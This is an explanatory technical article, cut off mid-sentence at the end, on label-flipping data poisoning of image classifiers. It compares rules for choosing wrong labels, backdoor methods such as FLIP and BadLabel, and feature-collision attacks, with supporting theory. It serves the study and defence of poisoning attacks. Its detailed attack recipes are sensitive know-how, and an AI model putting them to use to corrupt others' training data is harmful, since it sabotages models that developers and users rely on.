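# How the choice of wrong labels in data poisoning affects attacks and learned features

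## Mislabelled training data and the features a network learns

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the training examples so that a model someone else trains on the data makes the mistakes the attacker wants. In the simplest version, the attacker changes only labels. For example, they might relabel a photograph of a dog as "cat" without altering the image. This is a label flip, and the photograph with its new label is a poisoned example.

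In a dataset with two classes, each example has only one wrong label, so the attacker chooses only which examples to flip. With ten classes, each example has nine wrong labels, and the attacker can also choose among them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines label flipping as replacing the label $y$ with $1-y$ when there are two classes, and with a randomly chosen wrong label when there are more. An attacker could instead pick the class that looks most like the true one, or least like it, and the same number of flips might then do quite different damage.

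### Labels and who supplies them

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, to one class from a fixed list. In supervised learning, the developer trains it on inputs paired with labels that are meant to name the correct class. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's answers fit the labels. The labels are the algorithm's only information about which class is correct, so if a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", the algorithm trains the model to answer "cat" for that picture.

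Many poisoning experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including dog, cat, truck and deer. Each class has 5,000 images for training and 1,000 held back to test the trained model.

Developers often get their labels from someone else. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, give crowd annotation as one example. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled the more than 14 million images of ImageNet, a standard vision dataset, and anyone willing can join such a pool for a small fee. Honest workers make many mistakes, which makes deliberate ones by a colluding group harder to spot. Their other example is knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model on clean images but takes the labels from the predictions of an existing "teacher" model, so whoever controls the teacher also controls the labels.

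These two routes still motivate research. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, assume an attacker who supplies only labels and a defender who receives every image intact but has no trusted subset of labels to check against. Their attacker flips 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, a poisoning rate of 3%.

The evidence on how label choice affects poisoning comes almost entirely from experiments. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. The incidents it documents involve Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders sent them. None of these incidents involved a hired annotator who flipped labels.

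### What the attacker wants

Some attackers only want to make a model perform worse overall. NIST classifies this as an availability attack, and other authors call it untargeted or indiscriminate poisoning. An attacker using plain label flips may have to change a large share of the training set, and the damage shows up in the accuracy figures that developers routinely check.

A more selective attacker wants the model to misclassify images of one class as another, such as dogs (the source class) as cats (the target class). *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) shows why this attack is harder to notice. When 40% of the participants in its CIFAR-10 experiment relabelled all their dogs as cats, the trained model no longer recognised any dogs in the test set, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

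The narrowest goal is to make the model misidentify particular inputs, such as one chosen person's photograph or any image that carries a trigger. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner or a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. In a backdoor attack, which uses a trigger, the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then it might label a truck as a deer. This attack requires more of the attacker, who must also be able to add the trigger to inputs after deployment.

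NIST uses "targeted" for attacks on a small number of chosen inputs, whereas Tolpegin and colleagues use it for attacks on a whole class. *GShield* (2025), a paper on defences for federated learning, uses it in the second sense. Two "targeted" attacks can therefore have different aims, and their success rates may not be comparable.

Even with the aim fixed, attack success rates need a baseline. The rate is the share of targeted test inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker wanted, and some of those errors would have happened without the attack. Dey and Islam measured this baseline by training a model on entirely clean labels. It still classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer. A 6% success rate would therefore show no benefit from an attack on the dog-cat pair, but a real effect on the truck-deer pair. The baseline also depends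 on the network. The weaker, unpoisoned model of Tolpegin and colleagues mistook 200 of the 1,000 test dogs for cats, compared with 16 airplanes for birds. Comparisons of wrong labels need to account for the baseline because models confuse similar classes more often even without poisoning.

### Flipped labels and altered inputs

A label flip gives an unaltered input a false label, whereas in clean-label poisoning the attacker alters the input slightly and leaves it with a label that a human checker would accept. Clean-label poisoning suits attackers who don't control the labelling. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical attacker who leaves a correctly labelled face image on the web, waits for a data-collection bot to scrape it, and thereby controls how a face-recognition system identifies a chosen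 person. Malware detection is similarly exposed, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform while antivirus software assigns the label.

The method behind the face example is feature collision. The attacker searches for an image that stays close to its original in pixels but whose internal representation in a network lies close to that of the input they want misclassified. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write the search as

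$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2,$$

where $x_b$ is the original image, $x_t$ the input under attack, $f$ the part of the network that computes the representation, and $\beta$ the weight on looking innocent. The attacker needs a usable guess at $f$, and these attacks become brittle when the victim's architecture and training settings are unknown.

A basic label flip requires no knowledge of the model and almost no computation. Its weakness is that anyone who looks at the picture and the label together can see that they don't match.

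Conventional backdoor attacks stamp a trigger on some training images and relabel those images as the target class. Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker can implant a backdoor through the choice of labels alone, leaving every training image unchanged. Clean images had long seemed to guarantee safety, and the same researchers had first found some support for that view. When they distilled a student from a conventionally backdoored teacher, the trigger worked on the teacher 99.8% of the time and on the student 0.2% of the time.

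### Federated learning

Federated learning gives outsiders control over labels by design. Many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model while their data stays with them. In the version that Tolpegin and colleagues attack, a central server sends out the current parameters, a few available participants each train on their own data and return updated parameters, and the server averages what comes back:

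$$\theta_r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_{r,i}.$$

Here $\theta_{r,i}$ is the update from participant $i$ in round $r$, and $k$ is the number of participants in that round (5 out of 50 in the experiments). The server then starts the next round from $\theta_r$. A malicious participant can relabel everything on their own device, and the server never sees the examples. But each participant holds only a small part of the data and knows little about what the others hold.

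Federated learning is widely used. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in next-word prediction on Android, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, hospital records and bank fraud detection. It also describes a newer Google system that no longer trains on the phone. Devices upload encrypted data, and protected hardware on the server decrypts it only for programs published in advance. The examples still come from the clients and the operator still cannot read them, so a wrong label would be no easier to spot by eye.

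### From features to a predicted class

In a deep network for classification, many early layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called features, and a much simpler last layer turns these features into a class. Training shapes the features to make this last step easy. If two photographs have similar features, the last layer produces similar outputs for them, however different their pixels are.

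The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of the features over all training examples of class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all classes together. On poisoned data, the class means depend on whether examples are grouped by their supplied labels or their true ones. Dey and Islam use the supplied labels, as any real defender must, and note that the flipped examples then contaminate the mean of the target class. A researcher who knows the true labels can compute the means from those instead, and the difference between the two versions grows as more labels are flipped.

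The last layer is linear. It holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a number $b_c$, the bias, for every class, and computes a score $z_c = w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c$, also called a logit. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the usual loss for an example with label $y$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. It is near zero when the model gives the label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

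Suppose a partly trained network gives a photograph of a dog a 20% probability of being a cat and a 0.1% probability of being a truck. The photograph's loss is about 1.6 if it is relabelled as a cat and about 6.9 if it is relabelled as a truck. The gradient that raises the labelled class's score differs less, because it is proportional to $1-p_y$, which is 0.8 for cat and 0.999 for truck. These values don't determine which label an attacker should choose, because they describe only the effect on the relabelled photograph, and the attacker usually cares about how the model will classify other photographs later.

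Between any two classes $a$ and $b$ runs a decision boundary, the set of points where their scores tie:

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot h + (b_a-b_b) = 0.$$

This boundary is flat in feature space, but the early layers determine its shape in pixel space, where it can be contorted. Flipped labels can therefore change a prediction either by moving the boundary or by changing the early layers so that they map the same photograph to different features. Accuracy does not distinguish between these two effects, which is one reason to measure the features directly.

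### Neural collapse

Those features can end up in a strikingly regular arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training set. They covered seven datasets and three families of network, 480 trained models in all, and saw the same geometry emerge across them. They named it neural collapse. (Model collapse is something else, a failure of generative models that feed on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.) With $C$ classes, and with $h_{i,c}$ for the features of the $i$-th example of class $c$, it has four properties:

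1. Variability collapse (NC1). All training examples of a class gather at their class mean, so the spread within classes vanishes: $\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{\top} \to 0$.
2. Evenly spread means (NC2). Seen from the global mean, the class means become equally distant and point as far apart from one another as they can: $\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\;\mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$ for any two different classes. The technical name for this shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
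3. Self-duality (NC3). Each class's weight vector in the last layer lines up with its class mean: $\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|}-\frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|} \to 0$.
4. Nearest class mean (NC4). The last layer ends up choosing whichever class mean is closest: $\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle around the global mean. With ten, every pair of means is about 96 degrees apart. Definitions of the fourth property vary a little. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) requires the biases to become equal and treats the nearest-mean rule as a consequence.

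Under the second property, all the class means are equally far apart, so dog is no closer to cat than to truck, and the distances give no basis for choosing wrong labels by similarity. Papyan and colleagues similarly conclude that a collapsed network has no tendency to confuse one pair of classes more than another. Yet real networks confuse dogs with cats far more often than trucks with deer. Part of the explanation is that the four properties describe training examples, and a new photograph need not land on any class mean.

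Perfect collapse is also rare in practice, according to Kim and Yoon (2026) in *MahaVar*, although the tendency towards it appears well before training ends. Koromilas and colleagues attribute this to the standard loss, which a network can keep lowering by making its features larger without improving the angles between them. Perfect collapse also requires at least $C-1$ feature dimensions for $C$ classes, and some networks have too few. ViT-B, a common image model, has 768 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Trained networks therefore usually keep some differences in distance between classes, but the size of these differences depends on the network and how long it trained.

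Neural collapse begins once training error reaches zero, so on a poisoned training set it begins only after the network has fitted the wrong labels too. The theory also assumes classes of equal size. Relabelling 1,500 of CIFAR-10's dog images as cat leaves 3,500 training images labelled dog and 6,500 labelled cat, and this imbalance can by itself distort the even spacing of the class means.

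## Rules for choosing the wrong label

Most of the rules below determine which wrong class each relabelled example gets, but not which examples to relabel. Even when the attacker wants to change the prediction for a single image, the choice of wrong class appears to have a large effect on how hard the attack is, according to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025).

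The $C$ classes are numbered from 0 to $C-1$, $y$ is the true class of an example $x$, and $y'$ is its wrong label. Some rules use a reference model, which can be any classifier the attacker can run and need not be the victim's. $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to class $c$ for $x$.

### Rules that need only the list of classes

The simplest rule picks a wrong class uniformly at random:

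$$y' \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\big(\{0,\dots,C-1\}\setminus\{y\}\big).$$

Shin, Ha and colleagues (2020) point out in *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* that some researchers draw the replacement label from all $C$ classes rather than only the $C-1$ wrong ones, so some "flipped" examples keep their correct label by chance. With ten classes and a nominal noise rate of 40%, drawing from all ten classes makes only 36% of the labels wrong, compared with 40% when drawing from the nine wrong ones.

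The next-index rule moves every class up by one number, and the last class wraps round to the first:

$$y' = (y+1) \bmod C.$$

The rule that relabels each class as the next one goes by several names, including "asymmetric-next", "NextCycle" and "pair flipping". Other rules use different arithmetic on the class numbers. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) relabels the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by $y' = 10-y$, which turns a 3 into a 7. The formula leaves 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, which isn't a digit, so a working version needs exceptions for 0 and 5.

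An attacker can also split the classes into fixed pairs and swap the labels within each pair. If the pairs follow the numbering, the rule is

$$y' = \begin{cases} y+1 & \text{if } y \text{ is even},\\ y-1 & \text{if } y \text{ is odd}.\end{cases}$$

One rule swaps the labels of consecutive classes in pairs. On CIFAR-10, it swaps airplane with automobile, bird with cat, deer with dog, frog with horse, and ship with truck. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) calls this rule "NearSwap" but uses it to guide changes to images, not to flip labels. The paper numbers classes from 1, so its formula adds 1 to odd labels and subtracts 1 from even ones. Applying the formula to labels that start at 0 gives different pairs, such as cat with deer.

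### Two meanings of "neighbouring class"

"Near" in "NearSwap" refers to closeness in the class numbering. Elsewhere, a neighbouring class is one whose examples look similar or have similar features. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, so classes with adjacent numbers are not necessarily similar.

| Number | True class | Next-index label | Label in the usual similar-class list |
|---|---|---|---|
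| 0 | airplane | automobile | unchanged |
| 1 | automobile | bird | unchanged |
| 2 | bird | cat | airplane |
| 3 | cat | deer | dog |
| 4 | deer | dog | horse |
| 5 | dog | frog | cat |
| 6 | frog | horse | unchanged |
| 7 | horse | ship | unchanged |
| 8 | ship | truck | unchanged |
| 9 | truck | airplane | automobile |

The last column shows the list that most label-noise experiments on CIFAR-10 use, according to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024). It never gives a class the same wrong label as the next-index rule. Versions of the list differ slightly. For example, *Conveyance* (2026) relabels cats as dogs but doesn't change the labels of dogs.

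Evidence from both people and models supports pairing cat with dog and truck with automobile. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), paid workers relabeled the CIFAR-10 training images and confused trucks with automobiles roughly 25–30% of the time, far more often than other pairs. Dey and Islam used a pretrained image encoder to count how many label flips would blend in with the surrounding images for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes. The highest counts were for dog to cat (265), truck to automobile (83), cat to dog (82) and automobile to truck (72). The count was zero for 29 pairs, including truck to deer.

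Several papers nevertheless justify the next-index rule, which relabels each class as the next-numbered one, by appealing to similarity between classes. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) presents pair flipping as a simulation of labellers who confuse only very similar classes, but defines it by the next-index rule. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) flips similar classes on CIFAR-10 but uses the next-index rule on CIFAR-100 under the same heading. Wei and colleagues motivate their "asymmetric" noise with a labeller who mistakes a truck for an automobile, but they include the next-index rule as one type of it, and on CIFAR-10 that rule labels trucks as airplanes.

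The word "asymmetric" doesn't identify a specific rule, so a reader has to check the formula or the list of flips. A common hybrid rule for CIFAR-100 rotates the labels within each of the dataset's 20 families of five classes. The class numbering still determines the exact wrong label, but that label always comes from the same family as the true one.

### Rules that need a reference model

An attacker with a reference model can measure similarity instead of guessing it. Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022), in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, compute the class means $\mu_c$ of the features and choose the wrong class whose mean is closest:

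$$y' = \arg\min_{c\neq y}\|\mu_c-\mu_y\|.$$

This is the nearest-incorrect-class rule applied to whole classes, so every relabelled example of a source class gets the same label. Sun and colleagues expect a nearby target to require a smaller change to the model, and a smaller change to be more likely to persist after averaging with honest participants' updates. In federated learning, the attacker can use the shared model as the reference model. The attacker needs examples of every class to compute the means, and has to wait until the shared model has nearly finished training because the distances are hard to measure before then.

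A participant who holds only examples of the source class can't compute the other means. For this case Sun and colleagues give the source examples each wrong label in turn, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights $W$, and keep the label with the smallest gradient:

$$y' = \arg\min_{c\neq y}\Big\|\nabla_W \sum_{x\in S}-\log p_c(x)\Big\|,$$

where $S$ is the set of source examples. A short calculation shows what this measures. The part of the gradient that belongs to class $j$ is $\sum_x (p_j(x)-\mathbf{1}[j=c])\,h(x)$. Squaring the norm and dropping every term that doesn't depend on $c$ leaves

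$$y' = \arg\max_{c\neq y}\sum_{x\in S}p_c(x)\,\big(h(x)\cdot s\big),\qquad s=\sum_{x\in S}h(x).$$

One rule is to choose the wrong class to which the model already gives the most probability across the source examples, with extra weight on examples whose features are typical of the source class. This measures the model's confusion between classes, and it can lead to a different choice than the distance between class means.

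Shin and colleagues measure confusion more directly, using a trained network's confusion matrix, which counts how often the network mistakes each class for each other one. They use these counts to set the probability of each flip, so a class's wrong labels can be spread over several similar classes. Their network classified only 53.12% of CIFAR-100 validation images correctly, which gave them many mistakes to count, but a more accurate network might have confused different classes.

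The same idea works for single examples. The attacker gives each one the wrong class that the reference model scores highest for that particular input:

$$y' = \arg\max_{c\neq y}p_c(x).$$

Wang and colleagues call this the "most confusing" label. One cat photograph might get the label "dog" and another "frog", depending on the cat's pose and the background.

The least-likely rule does the opposite:

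$$y' = \arg\min_{c\neq y}p_c(x).$$

The label that a reference model rates least likely is also the one with the largest cross-entropy loss. A good classifier may give several wrong classes probabilities very close to zero, so the least likely class could easily differ between two reference models.

The rule Lu and colleagues recommend depends on the victim's model. For support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose loss compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class, they consider that wrong class the natural choice. For neural networks, they consider the best choice unclear and suggest the label with the largest loss as a rule of thumb.

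### Labels found by optimisation

Instead of fixing a formula in advance, an attacker can search for the labels that lead to the most useful trained model. Jha and colleagues write the problem for a backdoor attack as

$$\max_{y'_1,\dots,y'_n}\; \mathrm{ASR}(\theta^*)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y'_i\big).$$

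Here $\mathrm{ASR}$ is the attack success rate, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy on clean test images, $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and $\theta^*$ are the victim's trained parameters. Solving this exactly is infeasible because CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images allow $10^{50{,}000}$ labellings, and testing each one requires training a network.

Their method, FLIP, approximates the solution in three steps. The attacker first trains "expert" models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and saves the parameters $\theta_k$ along the way. Next, the attacker gives every clean image a soft label, which is a probability for each class instead of a single answer. Starting from $\theta_k$, one training step on the backdoored batch leads to $\theta_{k+1}$, and one step on the clean images with soft labels leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to bring the two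 together by reducing

$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}.$$

Finally, the attacker turns the soft labels back into ordinary ones. The attacker scores each image by subtracting its true-class logit from its highest wrong-class logit, then relabels only the highest-scoring images, giving each the wrong class with the highest logit for that image. The main experiments used 50 experts, each trained for 20 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set).

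Most of FLIP's label flips share a source class and a target class, although the method doesn't require this. Dey and Islam examined 1,500 flips meant to make a model classify trucks with the trigger as deer. Of these, 1,297 changed the labels of truck images, and 1,209 assigned the label deer. For a dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 flips changed the labels of dog images, and 1,499 assigned the label cat.

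Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BadLabel*, optimise for general damage instead. They train a network on correct labels and keep an "affinity" score $z(i,c)$ for every example $i$ and class $c$. The score starts at 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and after every epoch they move it against the gradient of the loss with respect to the label. With cross-entropy that gradient is $-\log p_c(x_i)$, so, leaving aside a normalisation after each epoch, the final score is

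$$z_T(i,c)=\mathbf{1}[c=y_i]+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_c^{(t)}(x_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $p^{(t)}$ are the network's probabilities at epoch $t$. They flip the examples with the lowest scores, each to its lowest-scoring class. This is close to a least-likely rule averaged over the whole of training, and it also decides which examples to flip.

Earlier optimised attacks mostly dealt with two classes, where each example has only one possible wrong label, so they chose only which examples to flip. For instance, the attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) looks for the flips that most increase the average loss on a separate validation set.

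Optimised attacks differ in how much they assume about the victim. FLIP assumes the attacker knows the training images and the network architecture, although Jha and colleagues also report success when that knowledge is incomplete. BadLabel requires the attacker to have the correctly labelled training set and their own network. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes an attacker in between, who knows the type of model the victim will fit but not the loss, training procedure or resulting weights.

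### How the rules differ

These rules differ in three ways: how close the wrong class is to the true one, whether all relabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label, and whether the attacker chooses the label per class or per example.

| Rule | Closeness of the wrong class | Same wrong label within a class? | Set per | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Left to chance | No | Example, by lot | List of classes |
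| Next-index | Depends on the numbering | Yes | Class | Numbered list of classes |
| Swaps within fixed pairs | Depends on the pairing | Yes | Class | List of classes, or a judgement of which look alike |
| Nearest class mean | Close | Yes | Class | Reference model and examples of every class |
| Highest-scoring wrong class | Close | No | Example | Reference model |
| Least likely | Far | No | Example | Reference model |
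| FLIP | Depends on the attacker's target | Mostly, but not by design | Example | Training images, trigger and an approximation of the victim's training |
| BadLabel | Far | Not required | Example | Correctly labelled training set and a network to train |

A consistent class map also has to give different classes different wrong labels. The next-index rule always does this, and pair swaps do when the number of classes is even. The nearest-class-mean rule might not, because two classes can share a nearest neighbour. For example, if cat and horse are both closest to dog, the attacker relabels both as dog.

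### The noise transition matrix

Researchers who study label noise summarise a rule as a table of probabilities. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) defines the noise transition matrix $T$ by

$$T_{ij}=P(\text{given label}=j\mid\text{true class}=i).$$

Each row shows how the labels for one true class are distributed, so it adds up to 1. The diagonal holds the share of each class's labels that stay correct. Some papers, including *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, swap the rows and columns.

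Take a dataset with four classes in the order automobile, cat, dog, truck, and suppose an attacker relabels 30% of each class. The uniformly random, next-index and nearest-class rules give

$$T_{\text{random}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.7&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.7&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

$$T_{\text{next}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3&0&0\\0&0.7&0.3&0\\0&0&0.7&0.3\\0.3&0&0&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

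$$T_{\text{nearest}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0&0&0.3\\0&0.7&0.3&0\\0&0.3&0.7&0\\0.3&0&0&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

if automobile and truck are each other's nearest class, and likewise cat and dog. The second and third matrices agree on cats and trucks. With this numbering, the next-index rule happens to choose the most similar class for half of the dataset.

In these rows, the correct label leads each wrong label by 60 percentage points under the random rule, and leads the single wrong label by 40 under the other two. Han and colleagues chose a harsher case with five classes. Flipping 45% of each class to a single wrong label leaves the correct label only 10 points ahead, while spreading 50% evenly over the four wrong labels leaves it 37.5 points ahead of each.

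Each column adds up to 1 in all three matrices, so classes that start out equal in size stay equal on average. The usual similar-class list for CIFAR-10 doesn't keep them equal. If an attacker applies it to 40% of the trucks, 3,000 training images keep the label truck and 7,000 have the label automobile, because no automobiles are relabeled as trucks.

A transition matrix can't fully describe a rule that chooses the wrong label based on the individual example. Suppose a reference model finds half of the cats most similar to dogs and the other half most similar to frogs, and an attacker relabels a random 30% of cats with the highest-scoring wrong class. The cat row then has about 0.15 under dog and 0.15 under frog. An attacker who tossed a coin to choose between dog and frog for each relabeled cat would produce the same row, but a network can learn from the photograph which wrong label to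 expect only when the reference model chooses it. Wei and colleagues allow for this difference by letting the matrix depend on the input, as $T_{ij}(x)$.

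## What theory predicts about the most damaging label

Theory does not yet identify the most damaging wrong label for a deep network. Existing results cover simpler models, most of them linear, and differ on whether an attacker should choose a class close to the true one or far from it. Much of this difference comes from differences in the attacker's goal. The label that disturbs the model's weights most is often a poor choice for making the model give one particular wrong answer.

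### How many flips outvote the correct label

Suppose an attacker relabels a random share $\eta$ of every class, and the victim's classifier learns to predict the most common label among similar examples. The attack then works only if some wrong label becomes more common than the correct one.

If the attacker draws wrong labels uniformly from the other $C-1$ classes, the correct label keeps a share $1-\eta$ and each wrong label gets $\eta/(C-1)$. The correct label stays ahead as long as

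$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{C-1}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta < \frac{C-1}{C}.$$

With ten classes, that threshold is 90%. If the attacker instead gives every relabelled example of a class the same wrong label, the condition becomes $1-\eta>\eta$, and the threshold drops to 50% however many classes there are. On CIFAR-10, this means 25,000 flips instead of 45,000. Spreading the flips evenly over $m$ wrong labels gives a threshold of $m/(m+1)$, so using two wrong labels instead of one raises it from 50% to 67%.

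This is the simplest argument for giving all relabelled examples of a class the same wrong label. It gives no reason to prefer one wrong class to another, because it assumes that every image clearly belongs to one class. Closeness starts to matter once classes overlap. Take a group of blurry photographs, 60% of dogs and 40% of cats, which the classifier cannot tell apart. If the attacker relabels a share $\eta$ of the dogs as cats, "cat" becomes the most common label when

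$$0.4+0.6\eta > 0.6(1-\eta),$$

which happens at $\eta = 1/6$. If the attacker relabels the dogs as trucks, "dog" keeps its lead until $\eta=1/3$, and the label that overtakes it is "cat". "Truck" doesn't win until $\eta = 2/3$.

The thresholds also assume that the attacker picks examples at random within a class. Flipping 1,500 labels at random among CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of dogs makes 30% of those labels wrong, but flipping the same number within a group of 2,000 similar dog images makes 75% of that group's labels wrong. The label-noise research in the next section therefore includes an analysis of concentrated noise in nearest-neighbour classifiers.

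For deep networks, the assumption most open to doubt is that the classifier follows the majority label. A large network can fit every training label, including the minority ones, by memorising mislabelled examples. It separates each one from similar examples without learning a general pattern from it. Experiments are needed to show how far the network's predictions on new images still follow the majority.

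### How hard one wrong label pushes

The majority argument counts labels, but a network learns through gradients, and these differ from one wrong label to another. For an example with features $h$ and predicted probabilities $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights is

$$\nabla_W \ell = (p-e_{y'})\,h^{\top},$$

where $e_{y'}$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of the wrong label and 0 elsewhere. Its size is $\|p-e_{y'}\|\,\|h\|$, and

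$$\|p-e_{y'}\|^2 = 1+\|p\|^2-2p_{y'}.$$

Only the last term depends on the wrong label, so the gradient is largest for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. An attacker who uses the least-likely rule picks this class if their reference model resembles the victim's.

Suppose there are three classes, the true class is 1, and the model's probabilities are $(0.55, 0.40, 0.05)$. Relabelling the example as class 2 gives a logit gradient of $p-e_{y'}=(0.55,-0.60,0.05)$, with length 0.82. Relabelling it as class 3, the less probable label, gives $(0.55,0.40,-0.95)$, with length 1.17, which is about 43% larger.

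It also has to close a much larger gap between scores. The model answers "class 3" only after the score of class 3 catches up with that of class 1, and by the softmax formula, this gap is $\ln(p_1/p_{y'})$. The table compares the two quantities for this uncertain model and for a confident one.

| Model's probabilities | Wrong label | Gradient size, as a multiple of $\lVert h\rVert$ | Score gap to close |
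|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | Class 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | Class 3 | 1.17 | 2.40 |
| (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) | Class 2 | 1.39 | 4.18 |
| (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) | Class 3 | 1.40 | 5.28 |

A small gradient step narrows the gap at a rate proportional to $1+p_1-p_{y'}$. For the uncertain model, this factor is 1.15 for class 2 and 1.50 for class 3. The gap for class 3 closes 30% faster but is more than seven times as wide, so the model needs roughly six times as much training on the example to predict class 3 as to predict class 2.

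An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer should therefore prefer a near label, and one who wants to disturb the weights as much as possible per flip should prefer a far one. For the confident model, the second attacker gains almost nothing from choosing the far label because the two gradients are nearly equal. Mislabeling the example matters more than which wrong label it gets. With its correct label, the example would produce a gradient of only 0.025 times $\|h\|$, so either flip makes the gradient more than 50 times as large.

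This calculation covers only the last layer. The gradient that reaches the features, and through them the earlier layers, is

$$\nabla_h \ell = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_{y'},$$

where $w_j$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $j$. When the model is confident in the true class $y$, this is close to $w_y-w_{y'}$, and its size is the distance between the weight vectors of the two classes. A far label can thus push the features harder even when the last-layer gradients are almost the same. Under full neural collapse this difference disappears too, because all the weight vectors are then equally far apart.

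A gradient also describes only one moment in training. Once the network has fitted a wrong label, that example's gradient shrinks towards zero, however large it was at the start. The label's total effect depends on the whole training run and on what the network changes to fit it.

### Support vector machines and the hinge loss

Much of the early theory of label flipping concerns support vector machines with two classes. Each example then has only one possible wrong label, so the research is about which examples to flip. A support vector machine places the boundary between the classes to leave the widest possible margin. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the training examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary.

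*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is a preliminary study of label-flipping attacks on tasks such as spam filtering and intrusion detection. According to Lu and colleagues, the attack flips examples that are not support vectors, because these are likely to become support vectors once mislabeled. An example deep inside its own class has no influence on the boundary while its label is correct, but after a flip it lies far on the wrong side and pulls on the boundary.

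Biggio and colleagues also proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples. According to *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the correction assumes that every label flips independently with the same probability, and it makes each example more likely to become a support vector. This spreads influence over more of the training set. However, an attacker who deliberately chooses which labels to flip violates the assumption about how flips occur.

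Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, treated the choice of examples as an optimisation problem, looking for the flips that do the most damage within a fixed budget. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) compares seven attack strategies on five real datasets. On most of them, the optimised attacks caused more errors than flipping the examples farthest from the boundary, the nearest ones, or random ones. Distance alone was therefore a poor way to choose which examples to flip, even for a model this simple.

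The majority argument also fails for support vector machines, which label noise can make less accurate even when most labels are correct. Minimising a loss is robust to label noise if the resulting model misclassifies new examples exactly as often as it would without the noise. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* cites a proof by Manwani and Sastry that minimising the hinge loss, as support vector machines do, is not robust even to uniform noise.

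With more than two classes, the attacker has to choose a label again. Lu and colleagues discuss a version of the hinge loss which, for an input $x$ with the wrong label $y'$, is

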